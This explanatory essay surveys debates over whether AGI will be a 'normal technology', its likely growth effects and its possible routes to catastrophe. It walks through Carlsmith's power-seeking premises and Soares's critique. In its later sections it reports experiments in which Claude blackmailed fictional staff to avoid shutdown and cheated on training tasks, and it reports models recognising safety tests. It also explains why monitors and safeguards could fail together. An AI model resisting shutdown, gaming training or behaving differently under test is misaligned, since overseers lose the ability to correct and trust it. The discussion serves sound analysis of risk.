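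They also doubt that AI will speed up the parts of work that most need it. Earlier software has already made many office tasks quick, and what remains slow is often slow for legal or political reasons. American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the harm from the delay is obvious. If lawyers on both sides of a case use AI to write twice as many arguments, they are more productive, but their clients may be no better off.

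### What "normal" means

An AI system may be able to do a job without anyone having put it in charge of that job. Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "intelligence" hides this difference, so they split it into capability and power, as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports. They define power as the ability to change one's environment. Tools, knowledge and institutions give people today far more power than their distant ancestors had, although the two are genetically almost identical. Similarly, a brilliant AI system might have little power if it had no money and could not act without a person's approval.

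Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep this power, with more and more human work consisting of telling AI systems what to do and checking that they do it. They think firms will mostly want this anyway, because poorly controlled AI makes costly mistakes, but they also want regulation to encourage it. They acknowledge that their view is a prescription as well as a prediction. This makes it weaker as a forecast, since firms may find that constant supervision costs more than the occasional mistake.

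The label "normal" has confused many readers. A review of the essay in the online law journal Jotwell called the label clever and predicted that it would lead to "constructive misinterpretation". The September 2025 guide explains that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable, since electricity and the internet were normal technologies that had effects nobody foresaw. Nor does it mean that AI is about to stop improving. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, some of them moved towards Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this was a mistake, because they expect AI's effects to be slow even if its capabilities keep advancing rapidly. They added that a breakthrough tomorrow should not make anyone doubt their view either.

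Their central claim is that a long chain of causes links an AI capability to its effects on society, with many points at which people can intervene. They call this claim "almost tautological", and it is hard to deny. But it does not imply that the chain will take decades to work through, which is a separate claim that could turn out to be false. According to a reader's comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer*, Narayanan has said that he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026.

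### Could AI remove its own obstacles?

The best reply to the diffusion argument is that AGI would be the first technology able to help with its own adoption. Factory owners had to rebuild their factories around electric motors because a motor could not help replace the shafts and belts. A system as able as a skilled employee could read a firm's files, learn its software, ask colleagues about what was not written down, and help plan the reorganisation. Firms regularly hire people without reorganising around each one. The comparison with electric motors therefore becomes weaker as AI approaches AGI. Second Thoughts suggests that AI might adapt itself to the job, and adds that bold start-ups or lightly regulated countries might adopt AI first and outcompete everyone else.

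The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* makes a broader objection. The group also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development and soon escapes human control. They expect AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years and become so capable that today's judgements of what it can't do will no longer matter. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the main obstacles lie outside the AI system, so a better design would not remove them. A more capable model does not by itself change a law or shorten a clinical trial. But they acknowledge in a footnote to their guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves self-improvement.

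Radiology is a good test of how much these outside obstacles matter. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them within five years. Thompson (2026) points out in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that radiologists' employment and wages were still rising ten years later. Narayanan notes in his slides that this does not seem to be because anyone has identified something radiologists do better than AI. If he is right, a more capable system would not necessarily replace them.

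Hospitals, courts and power companies are unusually cautious, though. A firm that sells software or advertising needs no licence, and its competitors can copy whatever works. So the diffusion argument is much stronger for some industries than for others, and the effects of AGI would probably be very uneven for a long time.

Even if the change came slowly, the outcome might not be normal. The forum post about the misnomer describes an interview in which Narayanan seems to imagine chief executives handing most of their big decisions to AI, and argues that such a system would be AGI or very nearly so. The Industrial Revolution replaced muscle power and left the thinking to people, but it is unclear what people would do if machines took over the thinking too. Narayanan would probably answer with his comparison to the internet. The internet now plays a part in most office work, which would have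 sounded crazy at the start, yet it took decades to spread and had small effects on productivity. He sums up the future of work in his slides as "Everything will change yet mostly stay the same".

The post makes the stronger argument here. "Normal" is a reasonable word for the route that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, but it is misleading about where that route might end. If machines came to do most human work over fifty years, the change would be gradual but still larger than the one electricity brought.

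### When one slow task holds back the rest

Even if every firm adopted AGI at once, output might rise less than people expect. The Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes the Stanford growth economist Charles Jones as saying that the computer on your desk is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, "but you and I are not 100 million times more productive". The American economy kept growing at about 2% a year.

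Jones's explanation is that production depends on its weak links. In 1986 a failed rubber seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, and the quality of its other parts made no difference. Tasks in an economy are rarely linked so tightly, but they often depend on each other. For example, a building firm that gets its architectural drawings for free still has to lay the bricks.

Suppose an economy spends 80% of its costs on tasks that AI can do and 20% on tasks that it cannot. Suppose also that the tasks are strong complements, meaning that doing more of one hardly makes up for doing less of another. A simple way to represent this is to let output be the harmonic mean of the two groups of tasks, weighted by their shares of cost:

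output = 1 ÷ (0.8/*a* + 0.2/*b*)

Here *a* is the amount of work done on the tasks that AI can do, and *b* is the amount done on the others, both compared with today. At present both are 1, so output is 1. If AI makes *a* ten times as large, output rises to 1 ÷ (0.08 + 0.2), or about 3.6. If AI does those tasks in unlimited amounts at no cost, 0.8/*a* falls to zero and output reaches 1 ÷ 0.2, or 5. Output can then rise further only if *b* rises. If AI could do tasks worth 99% of costs, the limit would be 1 ÷ 0.01, or 100, so most of the gain comes from the last tasks to be automated.

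This limit assumes that the remaining tasks get no extra workers. If labour were the only input, and everyone from the automated tasks moved to the others and did them equally well, *b* would rise to 5 and output to 25 times its present size. Many people could not retrain so easily, but over decades workers do move, as they did when machines took over farm work.

The result depends even more on how easily one task can replace another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). When σ is 0, production needs tasks in fixed proportions, like the wheels and frame of a bicycle. When σ is 1 or more, no task is essential. The harmonic mean corresponds to σ = 0.5. Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti give a general formula in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). If tasks that make up a share *s* of costs become free and nothing else changes,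 output is multiplied by (1 ÷ (1 − *s*)) raised to the power σ ÷ (1 − σ). The table applies this formula to four cases.

| Share of the economy that becomes free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (all software) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| One third (all cognitive work) | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 80% | 2 times | 5 times | 125 times |
| 99% | 7 times | 100 times | 1 million times |

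Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3. On that assumption, if AI did everything that a person can do remotely from a computer, and did it for free, the economy would get a one-time boost of less than 20%. That is a surprisingly small gain from something many people would call AGI. But the table also shows that the result depends heavily on σ. With 80% of the economy automated, output could double or rise more than a hundredfold, depending on the value of σ, which economists can only estimate from past data.

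### How weak links might delay an explosion

Jones and Tonetti estimate which tasks in the American economy machines have taken over since 1950, to see how automation has affected growth. No such record exists, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, and they call the result a "heroic measurement". They estimate that machines did about a third of tasks in 1950 and about four fifths in 2023. If machines had improved as they did but been given no new tasks after 1950, private business would have lost 87% of its later productivity growth. Growth came mainly from giving machines new tasks, which helps to explain why computers could become so much faster without making everyone rich.

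Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future with a model in which automation produces more ideas and ideas produce more automation. In the first simulation, AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, in which machines got better at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. Few people would notice the change, because growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are just 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%.

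In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points a year. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes in the model become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The simulation begins with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual rate, so the real economy is not on this path yet. In this simulation, weak links delay an explosion by about forty years but do not prevent it.

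Long-run growth depends on whether any weak links are permanent. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people might keep some tasks for decades, such as running a kindergarten class, rewiring an old building, or helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. In their model, if people must do 3% of tasks forever, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, assumed to be 0.5% a year. If machines can do everything, growth explodes. In the slower simulation, the two futures look the same for 75 years, so we could not tell from a long period of ordinary growth which was coming.

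Jones and Tonetti call their paper preliminary, and its figures have changed between versions. Bayesian Investor's reply, *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), cites 13% growth by 2040 as the paper's fastest case. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%, mainly because he thinks automation will happen sooner than Jones and Tonetti are willing to consider. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces most of the disagreement between the two groups to weak links.

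The critics are right that both simulations base the pace of automation on machines designed for specific tasks, so automation spreads from one task to the next. AGI would by definition be able to do most intellectual tasks at about the same time, and HLMI would leave no weak links except where people insist on a human being. But an AGI that could do intellectual but not physical work would still leave two thirds of the economy unautomated, and the table suggests a one-off gain somewhere between a fifth and a little over threefold. Much therefore depends on whether AGI would quickly make robots good and cheap.

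Slow growth does not mean that AI is safe, either. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the risks forward. AI has to improve nearly every link to increase production, but a person who wants to do harm needs to break only one. An AI system that is superhuman at software and not much else could help someone attack the financial system.

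### Acemoglu's small number

The lowest well-known estimate comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu. In 2024 he estimated that over ten years AI would affect about 4.6% of tasks, weighted by their importance in the economy, and would save about 14% of the cost of doing them. If 4.6% of costs fall by 14%, total costs fall by 0.046 × 0.14, or just under 0.7%. The same workers and machines can then produce about 0.7% more. That is less than 0.1 percentage points a year, which is too small to notice. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices and arrived at 0.7 points a year, ten times as much.

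Neither estimate was meant for AGI. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* notes that low estimates are generally based on the abilities of recent models, such as GPT-4, and assume slow adoption. AGI would change both of Acemoglu's inputs. Suppose that within ten years it performed half of all tasks, measured by cost, and made them 80% cheaper. Total costs would fall by 40%, so the same resources would produce about 1.67 times as much (1 ÷ 0.6). That would add about 5 percentage points to annual growth over the decade, more than doubling a typical rich economy's growth rate.

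Even this is far from explosive growth. An economy that grew by 30% a year for ten years would become almost fourteen times as large. Cheaper tasks alone could produce that growth only if costs fell by about 93%, which would require AI to do nearly every task in the economy for almost nothing. But people who expect explosive growth rely mainly on the feedback loops between research and output, which Acemoglu's multiplication leaves out. His number is a sensible estimate of what AI like that of 2024 might save, but we can learn very little from it about machines that do research.

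### Do present methods lead that far?

Some sceptics think the whole discussion is premature. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, published in September 2026, Newport writes that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, or whether one is possible. If it is, he thinks it is many important technical discoveries away, and that larger language models will not be nearly enough. AI companies answer that their models will make these discoveries for them. Newport calls this a "warmed-over version" of an idea from the 1960s, meaning I. J. Good's argument about the ultraintelligent machine.

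Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, have long made more specific objections. LeCun argues that a system trained mainly on text does not learn how the physical world works, and so cannot plan well in it. Marcus argues that neural networks are unreliable in situations unlike their training data and need to be combined with explicit rules and symbols. Each names something he thinks is missing, so in principle we can check whether newer systems have it.

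Newport's objection is harder to check because he does not list the discoveries he thinks are necessary. He also complains that talk of self-improvement lets people discuss science fiction without the technical details. That complaint is fair to Good, who gave almost no details, but not to the economists who now estimate the strength of the feedback loop. Still, their doubts about its present strength give Newport some support.

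Narayanan and Kapoor have a different reason for doubting superintelligence. They think skilled people in many fields already perform about as well as is possible. Chess is an exception, because more calculation keeps producing better moves. But an election depends on so many chance events that, in their view, even a vast computer could not predict it much better than a trained team with simple tools. They also predict that AI will not greatly outdo trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied that there is no reason to expect evolution to have made humans as good at forecasting as anything could be. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability comes from tools and training as well as biology, and that people with better tools will keep improving too.

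The argument about elections is plausible, but the one about persuasion is less so. A system can practise on millions of conversations and quickly learn which ones worked, so persuasion is more like chess than that argument implies. Second Thoughts notes that a ceiling on the *quality* of thought would not limit its speed or quantity.

Some sceptical claims also look weaker now. In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI's effect on real software engineering appeared modest. About a year later AI was writing most of Anthropic's code, although the gain in research speed was still unclear. They also described language models as good at "retrieving and applying memorized information". That description is now incomplete, because AI systems have produced new mathematical proofs. In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that researchers were nowhere close to AI self-improvement, which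 is hard to reconcile with the 2026 assessment by Chan and colleagues.

Other claims have held up better. In May 2026 Thompson quoted François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine reasoning, as saying that AI still could not do any 2022 job from start to finish without supervision, "not even translator or customer support associate". *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* describes a set of tests across ten mental abilities, on which GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, a model from 2025, scored 57%. Models of that generation did poorly at storing long-term memories, and an employee with that weakness would need supervision too. It is unclear whether larger models and better engineering can fix this or whether it requires a new idea.

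If AGI does require new discoveries, it will come later, but not necessarily much later. Newport stresses that AI is more than language models, and says that the systems that predict the shapes of proteins, beat people at games and drive cars through cities have very little to do with them. If progress stalled, researchers could turn to the methods behind those systems, or combine them with language models. Deep learning went from a minority interest to the dominant method within a few years after 2012, so "several discoveries away" could mean five years or forty.

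## By what steps could AGI lead to catastrophe?

AGI might change almost every part of life without threatening human survival, as electricity did. A catastrophe here means human extinction or a comparably severe and permanent loss of human control. For AGI to cause one, somebody or something has to turn its abilities against people, or people have to give up their influence without meaning to. Those who object must also fail to stop this and never get another chance to do so.

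AGI could lead to catastrophe in at least four ways. AI systems with aims of their own could escape human control. Terrorists could use obedient AI to kill on a huge scale. A government or company could use it to seize power permanently. Or people could slowly lose their influence because the economy and the state no longer need them.

Amodei, himself an AI developer, covers all four in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" appearing in about 2027, made up of 50 million people who are each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and who take ten actions for every one anyone else takes. A national security adviser would ask whether this country was hostile, whether terrorists could hire its citizens and whether a dictator owned it. Even if the country were peaceful, it might put everyone else out of work or change the world faster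 than anyone could handle. Amodei thinks humanity's odds are good if it acts carefully, and he grants that AI may advance too slowly for any of this to matter.

### Misuse, seizure of power and gradual loss

Few people who would like to kill millions know how to do it. Amodei argues that the skill and the motive are rarely found in the same person, because anyone able to release a plague has probably spent years training as a biologist and has a career to lose. The cult Aum Shinrikyo was unable to make a contagious weapon, and its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed 14 people.

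An AI system that guided an angry amateur through the work step by step would supply the missing skill. If 100 million people had such a system and one in 100 million used it this way each year, there would be about one attack a year.

Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that AI models might already double or triple the chance of success in some relevant areas, and the company added a filter to block such answers. Amodei thinks the best objection is that most disturbed people lack the patience for a project that takes months and might infect them, but he calls this "very flimsy protection". An attack that killed millions would be one of the worst events in history, but it would not end civilisation. Amodei's example of something worse is "mirror life", hypothetical bacteria whose molecules are mirror images of the normal ones, so that perhaps nothing on Earth could digest them.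 He acknowledges substantial scientific uncertainty about whether anyone could make them and what they would do.

People who already have a lot of power could use AGI to seize more. Dictators need soldiers, police and officials, who sometimes refuse orders. If AI flew the drones, read everyone's messages and wrote the propaganda, a ruler would need far fewer people to cooperate. A ruler with the best AI could also use it to build better AI, so rivals might never catch up. Nuclear weapons might not deter such a ruler, because there might be no clear moment to threaten retaliation against a takeover through surveillance and propaganda.

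Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, but also about democratic governments and AI companies. He wants democracies to stay ahead in AI, partly by refusing to sell advanced chips to China. That would benefit an American AI company such as his, though it might still be right. He concedes that staying ahead is in tension with taking time to make AI safe, so a policy that reduces the risk of dictatorship could increase the risk of losing control of AI.

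People could gradually lose influence even if no person or AI set out to take it from them. As AI does more of the work, employers and governments would need people less, and people would lose the leverage that makes the powerful listen to them. Amodei argues that democracy ultimately depends on the population as a whole being necessary to the economy. People might also come to let AI systems tell them what to do all day, and live comfortably without much freedom.

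This would probably be slow enough to notice, and voters could respond with taxes and laws while they still had influence. If some essential tasks always need people, as Jones and Tonetti think possible, people would also keep some bargaining power. These weak links, which would limit investors' returns, might therefore protect other people. Of the four routes, this one has the vaguest chain of causes, because it is unclear when the loss would become permanent.

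### Loss of control, premise by premise

Critics can examine loss of control more closely than other routes to catastrophe because *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), written at Open Philanthropy, sets it out as six premises with a probability for each. The worry is that, unlike other dangerous technology, a capable AI system with the wrong goals might try to spread and to stop people from interfering, because power would help it achieve those goals. Contamination from a nuclear accident, for example, is hard to clean up, but it does not *try* to spread.

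Carlsmith's argument concerns systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they model the world well enough to represent what they could gain from power over people. A system could have all three properties without being HLMI.

The first probability in the table is for such systems becoming feasible by 2070, and each later one is conditional on the earlier premises being true.

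| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some of them seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
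| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The first two premises look stronger now than they did in 2021. Carlsmith's main doubt about the second was that companies might get by with collections of specialised programs that do not plan. But AI already writes most of Anthropic's code, so there is real demand for systems that work by themselves.

The third premise is about alignment, which means making an AI system's aims match what people intend. Developers can't write a goal directly into a modern system, so they train it until it does well on something they can measure. In the process, it may learn to pursue something slightly different from what they wanted. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned about superintelligence, argues in *Why AI Safety?* that the objectives people give to AI will probably match their real objectives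 only imperfectly. Carlsmith agrees that perfect alignment would be very hard. But he argues that a system only has to behave well in the situations it meets, with people watching it and limiting what it can do, and that training strongly against visible attempts to gain power might help a lot. He therefore gives the premise a 40% probability.

The damage in the fourth premise is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith expects smaller accidents to give some warning, and companies have good reasons to avoid large ones. But he also expects some developers to be careless and others to feel that they must keep up. The fifth premise is a much bigger step, since a world that had suffered that much damage would still have governments, armies and a strong motive to act.

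Carlsmith says he has thought little about the sixth premise. He defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilisation, even if nobody dies. He answers the objection that the AI systems would create a good future themselves by saying that sharing power with AI may eventually be right, but that people should choose it and not have it forced on them.

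The product is 5.1%, and he would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that do not fit all six premises. Using low and high values for the premises, he got answers from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. Certainty about the first premise would have raised the product only to 7.9%, so he had probably also become more worried about at least one later step. The third and fifth premises leave the most room for disagreement. Doubling his probabilities for both to 80% would raise the product to about 21%.

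### Why would an AI system seek power?

The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) argues that an AI could have reason to seek power because more resources help with nearly any goal. A system whose goal is to prove theorems can prove more of them with more computers, and it can't prove any if someone switches it off. The agenda says there is no reason to expect AI to have a lust for power. People who seek power often enjoy it, perhaps because of evolution, but AI has no such history. Karnofsky adds, in *Why Would AI “Aim” to Defeat Humanity?*, that a system can "aim" at an outcome without having feelings, as a chess program aims at checkmate.

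The argument shows that power is useful, but it doesn't show that AI systems will seize it. A system that books flights gains nothing from controlling an airline if its goal ends with today's booking. The argument applies only to systems with goals that reach far enough into the future and planning flexible enough to find unusual ways of achieving them.

Amodei has a different objection, which is that pessimists mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof. In his experience, AI models do not pursue one narrow goal with perfect consistency. They learn many humanlike characters from their training text, and later training mostly selects among these. He finds this only partly reassuring, because a model might still pick up the idea of rebellion from science fiction, take a moral principle to a murderous extreme, or develop something like paranoia. Any of these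 could lead a capable system to do terrible damage, even without a general drive for power.

Some experimental evidence supports his version. When Anthropic's researchers told its Claude model that it would be shut down, it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown. Models from other companies often did the same. In another experiment, researchers told Claude not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. It cheated, and then behaved destructively in other ways, as if it had concluded that it was a bad person. The researchers fixed this by telling it that cheating on those tasks was welcome because it helped them find flaws.

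Critics say that researchers set up such experiments to produce bad behaviour. That is a fair criticism of the blackmail experiment, which used an invented situation, but the cheating experiment used real training tasks. Together, the results make it hard to argue that AI will simply do what its makers ask. They do not show how often a more capable system would seek power outside the laboratory, and the fourth premise depends on that.

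### Why would the safeguards fail together?

AI companies test their models before release, monitor them afterwards and could use some AI systems to guard against others. A catastrophe would happen only if all of these safeguards failed. If three tests each miss a dangerous system 10% of the time, and the misses are independent, all three will miss it only 0.1% of the time. But if 5% of dangerous systems can recognise a test and behave well during it, at least 5% will pass all three, and a fourth test of the same kind would hardly help.

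*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists this ability as a separate claim in the argument: some systems will be aware of whether they are in training or in use. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's safety tests as tests. When researchers altered a model's internal workings so that it would treat a test as real, its behaviour got worse.

Using several AI systems to check one another has a similar weakness. Amodei notes that people differ greatly, but AI companies use similar training methods and may build most of their systems from a few base models, so many systems could share the same flaw. Competition can also weaken every company's safeguards at once. Anthropic's filter against biological weapons accounts for close to 5% of the cost of running some of its models, and a rival could save that money by having no filter.

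The remedy is to use safeguards that fail for different reasons. Researchers can now examine some of the concepts inside a model, and may catch deception that its behaviour does not reveal. Companies can also start with limited uses and withdraw a system that misbehaves. Carlsmith thinks it is misleading to picture deployment as a single decision, because developers will learn each time they extend an AI system's powers. Gradual deployment works well against accidents, but is less effective against a system that behaves perfectly until it is powerful enough to misbehave without being stopped.

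### The trouble with multiplying

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, suspects that Carlsmith's 5% owes more to the method of multiplying six probabilities than to AI. He says that people like to look reasonably uncertain and so tend to give each step a probability near 50%. Six such steps multiply to about 1.6% and three to 12.5%, whatever the subject, and Carlsmith's estimate lies between the two. Soares therefore doesn't think that having six doubtful premises makes the argument weak.

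Steps may also share a cause. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careful or careless, and each of two failures has a 20% chance in a careful world and an 80% chance in a careless one. Each failure then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying these gives a 25% chance of both. But the chance of both is actually 4% in a careful world and 64% in a careless one, which averages to 34%. The first failure is evidence that the world is careless, so it raises the probability of the second to 68%. Carlsmith's method allows for this, since each of his probabilities assumes that the earlier premises are true. But few people can imagine that four bad things have happened and then judge the fifth without being influenced by how unlikely it seems today.

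Carlsmith tried to correct for this by reducing the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. The product is 4.6%, almost the same as before, although he admits that he already had the first answer in mind. In the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he also replied to Soares that refusing to split a claim into steps can hide how many things it requires. His example is a prediction that you will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, which requires several unlikely events that a fair estimate has to count.

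Stories about AI takeover can mislead in the same way. Each added detail makes a story easier to picture but less likely to come true exactly as told. Carlsmith has this doubt about his own argument, which feels to him like "a very specific way things could go". He adds that most of the people he discusses it with already share his concern about AI.

Soares would rather ask what survival requires. In his example, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, an easy alignment problem and a competent research community. If their probabilities are 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is only 22.5%. Carlsmith replies convincingly that humanity might survive without all three, for instance if researchers solved an easy problem in ten years. Eli Lifland, in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, makes a better version of Soares's point. The world has to reach a state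 in which no developer releases a system that takes over, and one developer building one safe system isn't enough. This is easy to forget when the question is about particular systems. Lifland's own probabilities for the six premises multiply to 30%.

Carlsmith's 5% also covers only one of the four routes, so finding one route implausible doesn't show that the total risk is small. As an illustration, if each route had a 5% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. The 5% for the other three is invented, though, and the routes are not independent.

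### The near-certain version

Soares and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky think disaster is almost certain if AI development continues on its present course. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in a Lawfare review). They see loss of control as the default outcome, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025).

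The claim is conditional, so it does not depend on when superintelligence arrives. Soares's figures in his comments on Carlsmith show which of the premises he is more confident in.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Lifland | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible by 2070 | 65% | 65% | 85% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 75% | 90% |
| 4. Power-seeking with high damage | 65% | 90% | 95% |
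| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 80% | 95% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Product | 5% | 30% | 69% |

Soares's product is about 13 times Carlsmith's, and the third and fifth premises alone account for a factor of more than five. For the third to hold, Soares thinks, alignment need only be too difficult to finish between the time one team builds a dangerous system and the time somebody uses one, even if it isn't uniquely difficult. He compares the hope that alignment will be easy to a programmer's hope that new code has no bugs.

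On the fifth premise, Soares expects a very small gap between an AI system that can do a trillion dollars of damage and one that can kill everyone. He thinks a system's abilities can jump once it understands a field well enough, and his main example is microscopic machines that spread unnoticed through the human population and then kill everyone at once. Carlsmith answers that technologies usually work badly before they work well, as early aeroplanes did. He also finds takeover stories harder to tell without such machines, engineered diseases or unlimited hacking.

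They also disagree about whether people would learn from a smaller disaster. Soares calls the coronavirus pandemic a $10 trillion warning that did not get governments to stop risky research on viruses. Carlsmith finds the comparison fairly compelling but notes that the public reacted strongly to nuclear accidents that did much less harm. If a rogue AI system killed 50 million people, he would expect research bans and even threats of war against countries that built large computing clusters. Soares concedes that such a disaster might be enough, but thinks an AI system is very unlikely to be just powerful enough to cause it.

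If the first premise is true, Soares's other figures imply an 81% chance of catastrophe. He considers that too low, and the book concerns machines more powerful than those in Carlsmith's argument. Still, "will die" is a stronger claim than an 81% chance of catastrophe, and the extra confidence depends on predictions about sudden jumps in ability that nobody has been able to test. According to Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a critical review of the book, AI safety advocates widely agree that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to take over the world, but disagree about whether humanity would die out. Amodei rejects even the claim that misalignment can be shown to be probable from first principles.

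The speed of progress matters to both sides. Carlsmith expects researchers to have years of practice on systems advanced enough to show the real problem. Soares thinks it makes little difference whether the final stage lasts three months or three years, because the outcome depends on how well prepared people are when it starts. But when Carlsmith asked about AGI that arrived only after 2070, Soares said he would give humanity much better odds.

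## How far apart are the experts, and what do they disagree about?

Carlsmith and Soares considered the same six premises and reached probabilities that differ by a factor of about 13. But they are only two people, and both had thought about AI risk for years. Other researchers have surveyed hundreds or thousands of people on similar questions, including economists who study growth and scientists who build AI systems. Most of those who forecast growth expect it to be fairly ordinary. Estimates of the chance of catastrophe vary so much that it is hard to say what a typical expert believes.

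### How fast do experts expect the economy to grow?

Karger and colleagues' forecasts of 2.5% and 3.5% growth come from a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran between October 2025 and February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 people who work at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Superforecasters are people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. The survey took about eight hours to complete, and the institute paid participants for their time, so the answers probably reflect more thought than most survey answers.

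The median growth forecast for the years up to 2030 was 2.4% or 2.5% a year in every group. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect about 2%, so the respondents were slightly more optimistic.

They expected AI to improve. The institute described three levels of AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a person can drive. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. Economists gave these scenarios average probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 13%, and the public gave it 18%.

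The table shows each group's median forecasts for annual growth in the late 2040s. "AI experts" are the company staff and the policy researchers together. The typical respondent saw a 10% chance that growth would be below the range in the last column and a 10% chance that it would be above it.

| Group | Growth, all things considered | Growth if AI progress is rapid | Range if AI progress is rapid |
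|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5% to 7.1% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% |

Over forty years, growth of 5.3% a year would make an economy about eight times as large, while 3.5% would make it about four times as large. That is a substantial disagreement, but both groups' forecasts are far below the 30% a year of explosive growth. Even the top of the AI experts' range is less than a third of that rate, and it applies only to the scenario they thought least likely of the three. People who work at AI companies don't all expect explosive growth, either. Jack Clark of Anthropic, who put his name to Chan and colleagues' paper on the intelligence explosion, told the economist Tyler Cowen in 2025 that he expected growth of about 3% to 5%.

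Published projections vary more than these medians. Arnon (2025), cited by the Forecasting Research Institute, projects that AI will make the American economy only 3.7% larger by 2075 than it would otherwise be. An economy growing at 30% a year would gain that much in seven weeks. At the other extreme, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly 50%, if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour.

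Many economists in the survey cited obstacles familiar from the history of electricity, such as slow adoption. They also expected an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of power and chips to offset part of the benefit. Several pointed out that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. Some thought rapid AI progress might even reduce growth, by causing a war or a social collapse. Respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect scientific breakthroughs before 2030 that would outweigh all these obstacles.

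Although economists forecast growth like that of the 1990s, they expected serious upheaval in the rapid scenario. They thought the share of American adults who work or look for work would fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI causing about half of the drop, or some 10 million lost jobs. They also expected the richest tenth of households to own 80% of the country's wealth, a share last seen in 1939.

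### Do they disagree about AI or about economies?

Two forecasters can differ about growth because they expect different AI, or because they expect the same AI to have different effects. Suppose two economists agree that growth would be 3.5% in the rapid scenario and 2.5% otherwise, but one gives the scenario a 7% chance and the other 20% (the 25th and 75th percentiles of economists' answers). Their overall forecasts differ by 0.13 × 1, or 0.13 percentage points. Now suppose both give the scenario a 14% chance, but one expects 3.5% growth in it and the other 10%. Their forecasts differ by 0.14 × 6.5, or 0.91 points, seven times as much.

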